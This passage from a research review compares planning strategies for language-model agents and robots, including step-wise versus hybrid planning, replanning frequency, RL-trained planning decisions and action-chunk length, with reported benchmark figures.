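Here d and b are depth and breadth, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and s is 1 for the step-wise agent and 0 for the hybrid. The controls account for features such as the type of the final operation. β₃ is the effect of step-wise planning on a question of average depth and breadth, while β₄ and β₅ measure how that effect changes as questions get deeper or broader. The method allows for dependence among the three runs of the same question.

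The researchers fitted the regression separately for each model on KQA Pro, on the three Freebase sets combined and on HotpotQA, making 12 fits. Greater depth significantly reduced accuracy in all 12, and greater breadth did so in 11. On questions of average depth and breadth, step-wise planning was significantly better in three fits: Qwen on KQA Pro, Qwen on HotpotQA and GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA. The largest of these coefficients, 0.458 for Qwen on HotpotQA, means that step-wise planning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6. Step-wise planning was significantly worse in three other fits: Gemini on KQA Pro, and Gemini and GPT-5-mini on the Freebase sets.

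Step-wise planning mostly did not show the expected advantage on harder questions. Of the 24 coefficients that could have shown it, 17 were not statistically significant, and six of the other seven were in the opposite direction. For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, β₃ was 0.081, β₄ was −0.238 and β₅ was −0.283. On a question one standard deviation deeper and broader than average, these add up to −0.440, so step-wise planning reduced the odds of success by about 36%. On a question one standard deviation shallower and narrower than average, the total is +0.602, so it increased the odds by about 83%. The exception was Qwen on KQA Pro, for which step-wise planning became more useful as breadth increased.

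However, the questions covered a narrow range of depths. Comparing the standardized coefficients with the unstandardized ones in the appendix gives a standard deviation for depth of about 1.6 calls on KQA Pro, 0.7 on the Freebase sets and 0.3 on HotpotQA. Joining HotpotQA questions adds parallel work but hardly lengthens the chain of dependent calls. The regression therefore gives little information about tasks in which dozens of actions each depend on the last.

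The original units in the appendix can also mislead readers. The coefficient for step-wise planning there applies to a question with zero depth and zero breadth, which cannot exist. For Qwen on KQA Pro, this coefficient is −0.852, even though step-wise planning helped Qwen on the average question in that set.

### Unreliable tools

Normally, if an agent asks for a relation that the database doesn't contain, the database tool finds ten with similar names and has GPT-4.1-mini look for a match among them. In the earlier example of Instagram's owner, such a tool might turn "parent company" into "owned by", and the plan would continue without interruption. This especially helps an agent that has to write its whole plan before seeing any of the database's vocabulary.

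To test recovery from failures, the researchers switched this matching off. For HotpotQA, they reduced the number of passages behind each search from ten to one. Both changes made empty results more common. If frequent feedback helps an agent recover, the step-wise agent should have lost less accuracy than the hybrid.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points for the hybrid and 3.3 for the step-wise agent across the five question sets and the three models other than Gemini. With Gemini, the hybrid lost 3.6 points, but the step-wise agent lost 9.6. The step-wise agent's largest losses with Gemini were 17.8 points on GraphQ and 19.0 on HotpotQA.

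GPT-5-mini's result on HotpotQA went against these averages. When each search returned a single passage, its score fell 6.7 points as a hybrid and rose 1.4 points as a step-wise agent. The hybrid had been slightly ahead with the normal search tool, but the step-wise agent was about seven points ahead with the single-passage one. Step-wise planning can evidently help with unreliable tools, although it did not do so consistently.

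### Repeated calls

Otani and colleagues link Gemini's poor step-wise results to repeating calls that had already failed. They counted the questions on which an agent called the same tool with identical arguments more than once. Gemini did this on 29.3% of GrailQA questions and 45.5% of HotpotQA questions as a step-wise agent, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% as a hybrid. When each search returned only one passage, the HotpotQA rates rose to 66.9% for the step-wise agent and 13.9% for the hybrid.

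In one example, Gemini had to find out whether John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert was a writer and film producer as well as a director. The search tool found information only about a different man, Richard Schlesinger. The step-wise agent reworded its search twice, repeated the second rewording, and then went back to the first. The hybrid also failed twice on Schlesinger, but it then made a new plan, looked up Albert, and returned to Schlesinger with a more specific search.

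The paper reports a weaker form of the same pattern in the other models. It is clear in GPT-5-mini, which repeated calls on 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks as a step-wise agent and 6.3% as a hybrid. GPT-4.1-mini rarely repeated calls under either strategy, and Qwen's step-wise agent never repeated calls more often than its hybrid.

Wrong answers also don't rise in proportion to repeated calls. Despite the large difference in repetition, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on HotpotQA was only 1.2 points lower with step-wise planning. Gemini repeated calls more often on HotpotQA than on GrailQA, but the accuracy gap between the two planning methods was 2.6 points on HotpotQA and 15.4 on GrailQA.

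This may be partly because the measure counts even one harmless repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts only three or more identical calls in a row. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) starts counting when an agent takes the same action in the same state for the third time. Under that stricter rule, a step-wise agent repeated itself on 44 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and failed 30 of those 44. It repeated itself on 51 of 100 cooking tasks and failed 44 of those 51. Such repetition is a strong warning sign of failure, but difficult tasks could cause both.

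The study's temperature setting may have made Gemini loop more. The researchers ran it at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. Google strongly recommends 1.0 for Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may cause looping. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* gives the same warning for Vertex AI, the service the study used. Both Gemini agents ran at 0, but the step-wise agent made more decisions and so had more chances to get stuck. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini ran at 1 and also repeated itself.

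Gemini 3 models also use encrypted records of their earlier reasoning, which developers must send back with each request if they manage the conversation history themselves. If the harness did not send these records back, the step-wise agent would have lost its earlier reasoning after every call. Its reasoning in the Schlesinger example is consistent with that, since at several steps it describes the investigation as just beginning.

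The prompts also differed. The hybrid's replanning prompt included a rule against repeating any completed step and a suggestion to change the arguments or the tool. The published step-wise prompts contain no such rule, although both agents received a search tool error message with advice to try a different question or tool. The difference in repetition may therefore come partly from the instructions.

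*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the rule made much difference. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared how likely each was to make a call before and after seeing it fail. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the call's exact text being in the model's input, regardless of the recorded result. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing its text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Larger models may follow such instructions better. The hybrid's input also contained the failed calls, so this mechanism alone doesn't explain why it looped less.

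An agent can also escape a loop without planning further ahead. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, detects repeated tool calls and prompts the model to write its summary, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Those loops arose because the model failed to detect that the task was complete, so the same prompt might work less well on loops that follow an error. Still, adding a step-wise agent with a loop detector to the study could have shown how much of Gemini's deficit came from looping alone.

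A model's general ability is not a reliable guide to whether it needs such a detector. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a set of scientific tasks, the weaker models often fell into loops. A small Qwen model made 16.55 tool calls on average and reached 23.4% accuracy, while GPT-5 made 3.41 calls and reached 41.3%. But in the experiments of Otani and colleagues, the two reasoning models looped most.

### Conditions that favoured the hybrid

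The researchers limit their conclusion to well-defined data lookups, and this limit is important because of how they chose the questions. For the database sets, they kept only questions with a reference program that ran without errors and produced the right answer, so a fixed sequence of calls could solve every one. For HotpotQA, they removed linked questions in which any step might return several candidates to check one by one, such as which actor in one film also appeared in another. A planner can't know in advance how many actors it will have to look up, so these are among the questions where seeing a result before choosing the next step should help most.

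Failures were also unusually easy to detect. When the search tool retrieved a passage about Richard Schlesinger, it reported that it had found the wrong person, and this error triggered a new plan. An ordinary search tool would have returned the passage without reporting an error, so the agent would not have replanned. The noisy-tool test made these visible failures more frequent but was not designed to test plausible wrong answers.

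In *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study, one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of 15 runs without a plan. In the planned runs, one wrong intermediate answer could spoil every later step, and the system's checks could not catch the error because each answer looked valid by itself. The researchers grouped the runs by whether the agent had ended up using a plan, so the groups may have differed in other ways. With so few runs, the result only illustrates the risk that undetected errors pose to a plan.

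The study also did not use the tool-calling functions built into commercial models, because they don't support writing a whole plan with placeholders. Both agents produced lists of calls in a fixed format. Sharing a format kept the comparison fair in one sense, but it may have put the step-wise agent at a disadvantage, since developers train many models to call tools one step at a time through the built-in functions. The format also left no obvious place for the thoughts that a ReAct agent writes between actions. GPT-4.1-mini, which has no hidden reasoning either, therefore chose its actions with little visible deliberation.

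### Related experiments since May 2026

No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest experiment is in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026). It covers 40 solvable problems, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds, and a program checks every action against the exact rules. In one condition, the model reads a full description of the problem and writes a complete plan. In the other, a ReAct agent gets the description through tool calls and acts step by step.

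All four models did worse step by step, even compared with a plain request for a plan:

| Model | Complete plan, plain prompt | Step-wise, ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 32.5% |

Asking GPT-4o to reason before writing its plan raised its score to 77.5%, the best in the study. The step-wise agents could have matched these results by retrieving the description, writing a full plan and carrying it out. Instead, they usually failed by attempting an action that the rules did not allow at that moment. Across the three step-wise designs, agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to individual actions too confidently, before they had a complete plan.

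This supports planning ahead when the agent has all the facts, and on problems that need much longer chains of actions than the database questions. The models are older, however, and each attempted every task only once. A single disallowed action also ended the attempt, and the researchers acknowledge that reporting such errors instead would have favoured the step-wise agents. Reporting them would also have let a full-horizon agent replan, so the experiment compares the two pure strategies and does not show how a hybrid would have done.

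Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 multimodal models in *Agent Planning Benchmark* and found systematic weaknesses in planning over long horizons. So although the two approaches were equally accurate on short, well-specified lookups, this may not hold as plans get longer, even when every tool failure is visible.

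## Experiments that vary how often an agent replans

An agent can replan only after a failure, at every step, or at some interval in between. Paglieri and colleagues ran agents at several points in this range. Their agents see every result, so the experiments vary only how often an agent writes a new plan.

### Planning every k steps

The researchers used two environments, both played through text. In Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), which they built for the purpose, the agent must reach a target node in a randomly generated network. It sees only the connections near its current position, so it can run into dead ends it could not foresee. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent has 17 actions for gathering food and materials, making tools and fighting monsters, and progresses by unlocking 22 achievements.

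Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, played both games without further training. One version of the agent never planned. The others wrote a plan every k steps, with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and chose their actions in between with the latest plan in context. Each version played 100 randomly generated games.

In both environments, performance rose and then fell as planning became more frequent. On Crafter, where the maximum score is 1, the published values are:

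| When the agent plans | Score | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps scored higher than never planning or planning at every step, but by less than the value of one achievement, and it used about 20 times as many output tokens as never planning. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the gain over never planning. An operator who pays for tokens might reasonably decide not to have the agent plan at all.

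Paglieri and colleagues counted backtracks in POGS, defined as moves that return the agent to the node it occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most and succeeded less often than agents that planned at longer intervals. They interpret this as the instability cost in their framework. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, apparently because they had no plan to follow. The count is a rough measure because it includes the backtracks needed to leave dead ends and misses loops through three or more nodes.

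The researchers also suggest that longer inputs may dilute the model's attention. This seems less likely to explain the difference between intervals, because the harness removes the old plan from the input whenever the model writes a new one.

### Other models and a third environment

Paglieri and colleagues call the best interval a "Goldilocks" frequency and describe it as a consistent trend across models and environments. The results of their additional tests, again with 100 games per setting, are less consistent.

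The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse the more it planned, both on Crafter and on TextWorld, a set of text adventures. Never planning hurt it less than it hurt the 70B model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the tags around its plan with other tags from its training. On POGS, it did better when it never planned or planned every 16 steps than when it planned more often. Planning every 16 steps almost always meant making a single plan at the start. The researchers suspect that a stronger model doesn't need plans for such a simple game. On TextWorld, planning helped Gemini only moderately, and the results were noisy.

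Planning at every step did poorly in most of these settings, but the advantage of replanning at intermediate intervals over planning once or not at all depended on the model and the game. A weak model's plans may be too poor to be worth following, and a strong model may play well without planning.

### Why a prompt was not enough

An agent that replans at a fixed interval can't replan early when something unexpected happens. Paglieri and colleagues first tried to solve this with instructions such as "plan only when necessary". The models interpreted these instructions inconsistently and often planned either at every step or never.

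The researchers describe these as initial attempts and give no figures for them, so a better prompt or a newer model might improve the results. But the instruction is hard to follow because the model has to estimate the planning advantage without any experience of what happens in the game after it replans or keeps its plan, and better wording may not fix that.

### Training a model to decide

To provide that experience, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example runs. The 70B model supplied these runs by playing 1,024 games of Crafter. In each game, it planned at a fixed interval, chosen at random between 2 and 12 steps. Sixteen prompts produced different kinds of plan, from the next subgoal to a review of the whole strategy.

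In the training data, a single general prompt replaced all sixteen. It instructed the model to write a plan if it had none or if its plan was out of date, and otherwise only to act. The examples included steps with and without planning, but they did not show when a new plan was needed, because the 70B model had planned on a schedule.

A second copy of the 8B model was trained on the same games with the plans deleted. It scored 0.286, compared with 0.343 for the copy trained with the plans. The actions in the training examples were identical, so the plans made the difference. They may have helped by explaining the actions during training, by guiding the agent during play, or both.

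The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the game and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. The formal objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ (R_task(sₜ, aₜ) − dₜ · C_tokens,ₜ)

Here R_task is the reward from the game, γ determines how much future rewards count, dₜ is 1 if the agent plans at step t and 0 if it doesn't, and C_tokens,ₜ is a penalty for the length of the plan.

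The main agents appear to have trained without this penalty. In early runs, the researchers penalised frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions, and the agents often stopped planning entirely. Once these penalties were removed, the agents still learned to plan less often and more briefly while their scores improved. This suggests that unnecessary planning was hurting their play, since planning was no longer directly penalised.

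A separate test restored the penalty at 0.001 or 0.005 per token, so a 50-token plan incurred one of 0.05 or 0.25. The agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent absorbs some of its planning into its weights and no longer needs to write it out.

### Results of the training

The full comparison covers agents that had only one of the two stages and agents that had both:

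| Training | Score without plans | Score when deciding when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Both stages | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without the supervised stage, the agent that could plan wrote about 10,800 tokens per game and scored lower than the one that only acted. After the supervised stage, the option to plan helped, and reinforcement learning then improved the planning agent by 0.044 and the non-planning agent by 0.012.

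The best 8B agent scored slightly higher than the 70B model that planned every four steps, which scored 0.379. The difference is worth about a fifth of an achievement, so the two performed about equally well. The 8B agent wrote 1,714 tokens per game, 85% fewer than the 70B model. But only the 8B agent had been trained on Crafter, so the reduction in tokens is better evidence for training on the task than for any particular way of timing plans.

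The experiment also doesn't directly test the timing of planning, because every trained agent either decided for itself when to plan or never planned. No agent was trained to plan every four steps, so a fixed schedule might have done just as well after the same training. In the test with the token penalty, agents that planned much less scored about the same, which adds to this doubt.

The researchers used GPT-5 mini to judge plans from 100 games, which gives some evidence on the timing of replanning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed within 15 steps from 16% to 20%, and the share of new plans made for a good reason, such as a new threat or low health, from 35% to 41%. The researchers also told the judge to count completion of the previous plan as a good reason, so the two categories can overlap. Even with no overlap, about two-fifths of the final agent's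 plans would fall into neither category.

The learned planning frequency was also sensitive to the training settings, including how strongly the model was constrained to stay close to its original behaviour. In shorter tests, agents with the weakest constraint tended to plan only once, at the start of the game, while those with the strongest continued to attempt many invalid actions. Performance was similar across the settings in between.

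### Following plans written by people

Collecting a diamond completes Crafter, but none of the agents managed it on their own. When a person wrote the plans, the agent that had gone through both training stages succeeded after about 20 attempts.

In the successful game, the person told the agent to look for iron in the east, find a place for a crafting table and furnace, put the furnace close to the table, and then make an iron pickaxe and collect the diamond. The agent chose the individual actions. Without human help, the agent could miss the furnace step. In one such game, it collected iron and tried to make the pickaxe without checking that a furnace was within reach. In another game with human plans, the agent sealed itself in a cave with a stone block to survive the night, which it had not done in any training run.

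These games suggest that the agent's own plans held it back more than its ability to carry them out, which supports giving the planning to a stronger model or a person. But they are demonstrations, not a controlled comparison. The person's plans also referred to the current state of the game, for example by mentioning that the agent already had coal, so the person supplied the timing as well as the content.

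How well the model followed a plan also depended on its training. The untrained model and the one with only the supervised stage made more mistakes in combat and departed from the plans more often. This matters for products in which a user approves or edits a plan, since approving a plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow it.

### Training agents to commit to several actions

Paglieri's agents save planning tokens but still need one model call per action. In *Act More, Decide Less*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) also trained agents to choose their commitment length, but their model can write several actions in each call, up to a limit.

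Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this in two ways. Some agents went back to one action per call, and others wrote action sequences so long that they failed more tasks. The only reward came at the end of a run and depended on success, so it contained no information about where a particular sequence should have stopped.

To supply this information, Yang and colleagues had the model divide successful runs into short routines and write each one as a small program. The end of a routine is a sensible place for the agent to stop and observe. For example, a routine in a household task might end when the agent opens a drawer, because its next action depends on the contents. During training, the agent can call these programs in some of its attempts. The method, called SPACE, translates each call into ordinary actions while keeping the stopping points. The model learns to produce such sequences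 directly, so it no longer needs the programs after training.

The researchers tested SPACE with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. They report success rates 7.0% to 31.3% higher than the strongest alternative in each setting, with 7.4% to 78.9% fewer model calls. These results support hybrid planning more directly than the Crafter results do, because success rose while the number of calls fell. Some of the improvement may come from the extra examples that the routines provide.

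Other researchers have seen agents trained with a simple reward drift to one extreme. In *Think Fast and Slow* (2026), the agent chooses among four depths of thought at each step, from an instinctive reply to strategic planning. Under standard reinforcement learning, agents moved towards deep thinking at every step, even when they started with a balanced mix. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that reasons internally by default and writes out its reasoning only for harder steps. Training rewards it for reasoning internally, provided it still completes the task.

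### Measuring how long reasoning stays useful

The case for occasional planning assumes that a plan remains useful for several steps. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all the written reasoning after a chosen step but kept the actions and observations, and checked whether the model would still choose the same actions. Some passages of reasoning supported only the next action, while others supported several.

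Generating new actions for every possible deletion is slow, so their training method, RACE, uses a quicker estimate. For each action a, it calculates

d = ℓ(a | with the passage) − ℓ(a | without the passage)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the action. If d is 0.1, each token has become about 10% less likely on average. RACE works through a run from the second step onwards and deletes a passage only if d stays below a threshold for the current action and all later ones. The model learns from the shortened runs and then continues with reinforcement learning, where the same test identifies steps at which it could have acted without reasoning.

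RACE cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks compared with ordinary training in the same two stages, with similar success rates. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained model completed 53.4% of tasks using 535 reasoning tokens per run. The original model, which reasoned before every action, completed 15.6% of tasks using 2,713 tokens. A sparse form of ReAct made little difference, completing 16.4% using 2,426 tokens, which fits the difficulty Paglieri and colleagues had with prompts.

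RACE can find reasoning that did not affect the model's actions. However, it uses the actions of a successful run as its reference, so it cannot find steps where more reasoning would have produced a better action. It is therefore better suited to removing unnecessary planning than to detecting when an agent needs a new plan.

### Triggers compared with schedules

An agent can also replan selectively without such training. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests an agent that maintains a belief about what its partner is doing and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts that belief. The agent replanned fewer than ten times per episode in most settings.

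The alternatives were to replan every ten steps, after certain events such as the partner completing a task, or whenever a second language model judged it necessary. They achieved similar rewards but usually replanned tens of times, and sometimes more than a hundred. Some scored higher in particular settings, but none did so consistently. The contradiction trigger greatly reduced the amount of planning but did not clearly improve rewards.

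*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar saving when it compared two ways for a planner to supervise a robot during long tasks. When the planner checked the scene every five steps, it made between 57 and 110 model calls per episode, depending on the model that controlled the robot's movements. When it replanned only after a progress report indicated a problem, it averaged between 0.2 and 2 calls. The second design relies on progress reports for much of the monitoring, so the comparison depends on having reliable reports that take little compute to produce. After the planner stepped in, the robot completed the task in 34% to 61% of cases.

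### How much of a movement a robot should carry out

Robot experiments are some of the most direct tests of commitment length. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model receives new images and predicts another.

These sequences differ from task plans in several ways. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a whole step of a task is comparable on a computer and a robot, but a mouse click is not comparable to one tick of a robot's controller. At 30 movements per second, a chunk of 20 lasts two-thirds of a second, and picking up a mug can take many chunks. A robot's typical error is a small displacement that grows with each movement, whereas a plan of tool calls is more likely to fail because of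 a wrong fact. Objects may also move while the robot's model is computing, and a new chunk may not join smoothly with the last. The best number of movements before replanning therefore does not indicate the best number of tool calls, but the trade-off between commitment and feedback is similar.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared fixed and adaptive execution lengths on a robot arm with four tasks:

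| Movements before replanning | Average success | Model calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.5% | 91.5 |
| 10 | 67.9% | 32.7 |
| 15 | 79.2% | 17.7 |
| 20 | 73.3% | 12.4 |
| Adaptive, 13.5 on average | 84.6% | 17.2 |

An intermediate length was again the best fixed option, and replanning most often was by far the worst. In the adaptive version, the model generates eight possible chunks, selects a typical one, and recalculates its movements while holding others fixed. The robot stops before the first movement that changes too much.

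The adaptive version succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, compared with 72 for the best fixed length. Its advantage came from a single task, hanging up a mug, where it succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts instead of 7. It did equally well on two other tasks and had one fewer success on the fourth. Hanging a mug requires very precise alignment, so extra feedback near the hook could plausibly help, but the sample is small.

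The timing of replanning can matter even when the interval between replans stays the same. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot replan every 50 movements but varied the length of its first chunk of movements, which shifted all the later replans. Across 50 tasks, average success was 93.7% with the best shift for each task and 82.5% with the worst. Choosing the best and worst of many noisy results exaggerates this gap. But in one task, they traced the difference to whether the robot made a new observation just before gripping a shoe.

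They then trained a small network to choose the execution length while leaving the robot's main model unchanged. It can stop after 15 movements or continue in blocks of five, up to 50. A successful run earns

1 + 0.7 · max(η, 0) + 0.3 · min(η, 0), where η = tanh(log(C_ref / C))

and a failed run earns nothing. C is the number of model calls in the run, and C_ref is the number in a run with the fixed length. Halving the number of calls raises the reward for success to 1.42, and doubling it lowers the reward to 0.82. The network cannot gain by saving calls and failing the task. This may be why it kept replanning, while the agents that Paglieri and colleagues penalised for planning often stopped.

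Average success over the 50 simulated tasks rose from 89.9% to 93.9%. On a real robot, it rose from 74% to 92% for grasping a bottle and from 44% to 84% for hanging a mug. In the simulation, the standard policy always carried out all 50 movements, the longest option the network could choose, so part of the improvement there could come from shorter chunks in general rather than better timing.

Another experiment shows how much the choice of fixed length can matter. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Commit While Futures Agree*, a robot samples several chunks and uses a learned model to predict their consequences. It carries out the chunk whose predicted outcome is most typical and replans at the point where the predictions diverge. On 24 simulated tasks, this method raised the success rate to 93.5%, from 88.1% with a fixed length of five movements. But in a separate set of runs without the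 method, fixed lengths of eight and ten both reached 92.9%. Adapting the length without choosing among chunks reached 91.3%.

An adaptive method can also do worse than a well-chosen fixed length. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested one on a robot that picked cubes from a conveyor belt. The method replanned early when the model was uncertain about its next movements, and it never beat the best fixed length. The model could be uncertain because several movements were equally good, and a new image would not help with that. It could also be confident when the cube was about to move away. Measuring the uncertainty also took time, which delayed the next chunk.

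The best fixed number of movements between replans on the conveyor depended on how much training the model had received. An early version did best when it replanned after five movements, with 71.1% success, and a later version did best at fifteen, with 66.7%. The later version hardly moved at the start of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, the scene had barely changed, and it predicted the same slow start again.

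## Experiments on how far to plan when facts are hidden

When an agent cannot see part of its surroundings, it can guess what is missing and plan all the way to the goal, or it can plan only as far as it can with what it knows. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues compared these two strategies with hybrids that move between them. Most hybrids performed better than one strategy and worse than the other, and a few did worse than both.

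This choice predates language models. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes K-planner, a classical planning program that can assume a sensor will return whichever value suits its plan, and that replans as it goes. In robot navigation, *FLAP* (2026) contrasts optimistic methods, which treat unknown space as free and risk collisions, with pessimistic ones, which treat it as blocked and can trap a vehicle in a dead end.

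### Aggressive and conservative agents

The aggressive agent guesses hidden facts and replans only when the environment rejects an action. The conservative agent relies on stated and observed facts and plans one subgoal at a time. After a failure, both agents continue from where they are.

Huang and colleagues tested each strategy with two ways of producing a plan. In the first, which they call a planner, the language model writes the actions itself. Their conservative planner follows ReAct, and their aggressive planner follows Plan-and-Act. In the second, a formalizer, the language model describes the task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a classical planning program uses that description to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

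A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the types of object and what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the objects, the current state and the goal. The planning program treats anything missing from the problem file as false, so it will never route an agent through a door that the file omits.

An aggressive formalizer therefore writes its guesses into the problem file alongside the observed facts. The conservative formalizer follows PDDLego+, a method from *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It describes only what the agent has seen, sets a subgoal within the observed area, and extends the files after each new observation. The predecessor of PDDLego+, *PDDLEGO* (Zhang, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), worked the same way but started from a ready-made domain file.

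### Coin Collector and a simplified ALFWorld

In Coin Collector, the agent moves between rooms to pick up a coin. In the original game, from *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018), the player also had to find out where the coin was. Huang and colleagues use a version with nine numbered rooms on a grid. The agent knows its starting room and the coin's room, but none of the 8 to 11 connections between rooms. Because it knows the destination, an aggressive agent can write a complete route.

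The agent can't use common sense to infer the layout from room numbers, so in one condition the researchers supplied ten statistics instead, such as that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of the maps. Five describe connections that occur in more than 80% of maps, and the other five describe connections that occur in fewer than 20%. The five likely connections join the rooms into three separate groups and leave room 4 on its own, so the agent still has to guess how to get from one group to another.

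The conservative agents never received these statistics. Huang and colleagues count any use of unobserved information as commitment, even using it to decide which room to explore next.

Their version of ALFWorld has five rooms, 15 containers and surfaces, and 15 movable objects. The agent must move one object to a place in a different room, without knowing how the rooms connect or where anything is. The contents are realistic, so a model can use common sense to guess, for example, that the hall cabinet is in the hallway.

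The researchers wrote 100 problems for each environment and tested DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or the simulator rejects an action. In Coin Collector, the agent gets one more attempt than there are hidden connections, and in ALFWorld it gets 20 attempts.

### The trade between failures and model calls

Planners solved almost every Coin Collector problem with either strategy, so the table compares the strategies by failed attempts and then by model calls per problem, both averaged over the three models.

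| Shortest route to the coin | Problems | Conservative | Aggressive | Aggressive with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 42 | 0.02 / 3.14 | 1.93 / 2.93 | 0.83 / 1.83 |
| 3 moves | 30 | 0.06 / 4.33 | 2.78 / 3.76 | 1.20 / 2.20 |
| 4 moves | 13 | 0.03 / 5.82 | 4.00 / 5.00 | 3.05 / 4.05 |
| 5–6 moves | 15 | 0.07 / 6.62 | 4.24 / 5.24 | 2.87 / 3.87 |

The aggressive planner makes one call per attempt, so on a solved problem the number of calls is the number of failed attempts plus one. It can save calls only by guessing better. The conservative planner made roughly one call for each action on the shortest route, including picking up the coin, which suggests that most of its segments were short.

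On the longest routes, the aggressive planner without statistics made 1.38 fewer model calls per problem and had 4.17 more failures. That is worthwhile only if a failure is less than a third as bad as a model call. With statistics, it made 2.75 fewer calls and had 2.80 more failures, which raises the break-even point to about one call per failure. On two-move routes, the break-even point is about 0.1 calls per failure without statistics and 1.6 with them.

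Huang and colleagues therefore recommend conservative planning when the agent lacks reliable background knowledge, or when failures are expensive or irreversible, as in a laboratory procedure. They recommend aggressive planning when the agent has good information and can easily undo its mistakes, as on a website with a known structure.

Coin Collector also makes wrong guesses easy to detect. If a plan says to go east to room 2 but east leads to room 5, the move still succeeds and the agent ends up in the wrong room. This happened in 809 of the 3,953 planning rounds by aggressive agents, but in all but four of those rounds the simulator rejected a later action in the same plan. The agents therefore almost always received a signal to replan, though a late one, whereas silent errors in tool calls give no such signal.

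On ALFWorld, planners showed a similar trade-off without being given any statistics. With Qwen, the aggressive planner averaged 2.67 failures and 3.67 calls, compared with 0.14 and 5.89 for the conservative planner. With DeepSeek, the aggressive planner averaged 2.83 failures and 3.81 calls, compared with 1.33 and 5.69 for the conservative planner. The budget limited Gemini to ten problems, where the conservative planner had both fewer failures and slightly fewer calls.

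Planning conservatively did not reduce formalizers' failures on ALFWorld. DeepSeek's conservative formalizer failed 11.58 times per problem and made 24.41 calls, compared with 10.65 failures and 12.34 calls for its aggressive formalizer. Qwen's conservative formalizer also failed more often than its aggressive one, and neither solved more than 30% of the problems. Writing a correct formal description was evidently harder than deciding how much to assume.

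Gong and colleagues had found that formalizers did better than models that wrote actions directly. With o3-mini, PDDLego+ solved 86% of their Coin Collector problems and 38% of their ALFWorld problems, compared with 52% and 5% when the model wrote actions directly. Their tasks and models were different, so the reversal may be due to newer models' better planning, easier tasks, or both.

### The fixed and free hybrids

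Huang and colleagues tested two hybrids on Coin Collector. The fixed hybrid starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. From then on, its prompts omit the statistics and include an instruction not to assume anything. The free hybrid's prompt lets the model choose in each round whether to pick a subgoal or infer what is missing.

These are the results for planners in the main run, again as failures and then calls per problem:

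| Planner | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03 / 4.23 | 0.09 / 4.43 | 0.00 / 4.45 |
| Aggressive | 3.10 / 4.09 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 2.61 / 3.61 |
| Fixed hybrid | 1.71 / 4.22 | 1.65 / 3.92 | 1.63 / 4.11 |
| Free hybrid | 1.08 / 4.07 | 2.16 / 3.63 | 1.18 / 3.96 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.47 / 2.47 | 1.51 / 2.51 | 1.62 / 2.62 |
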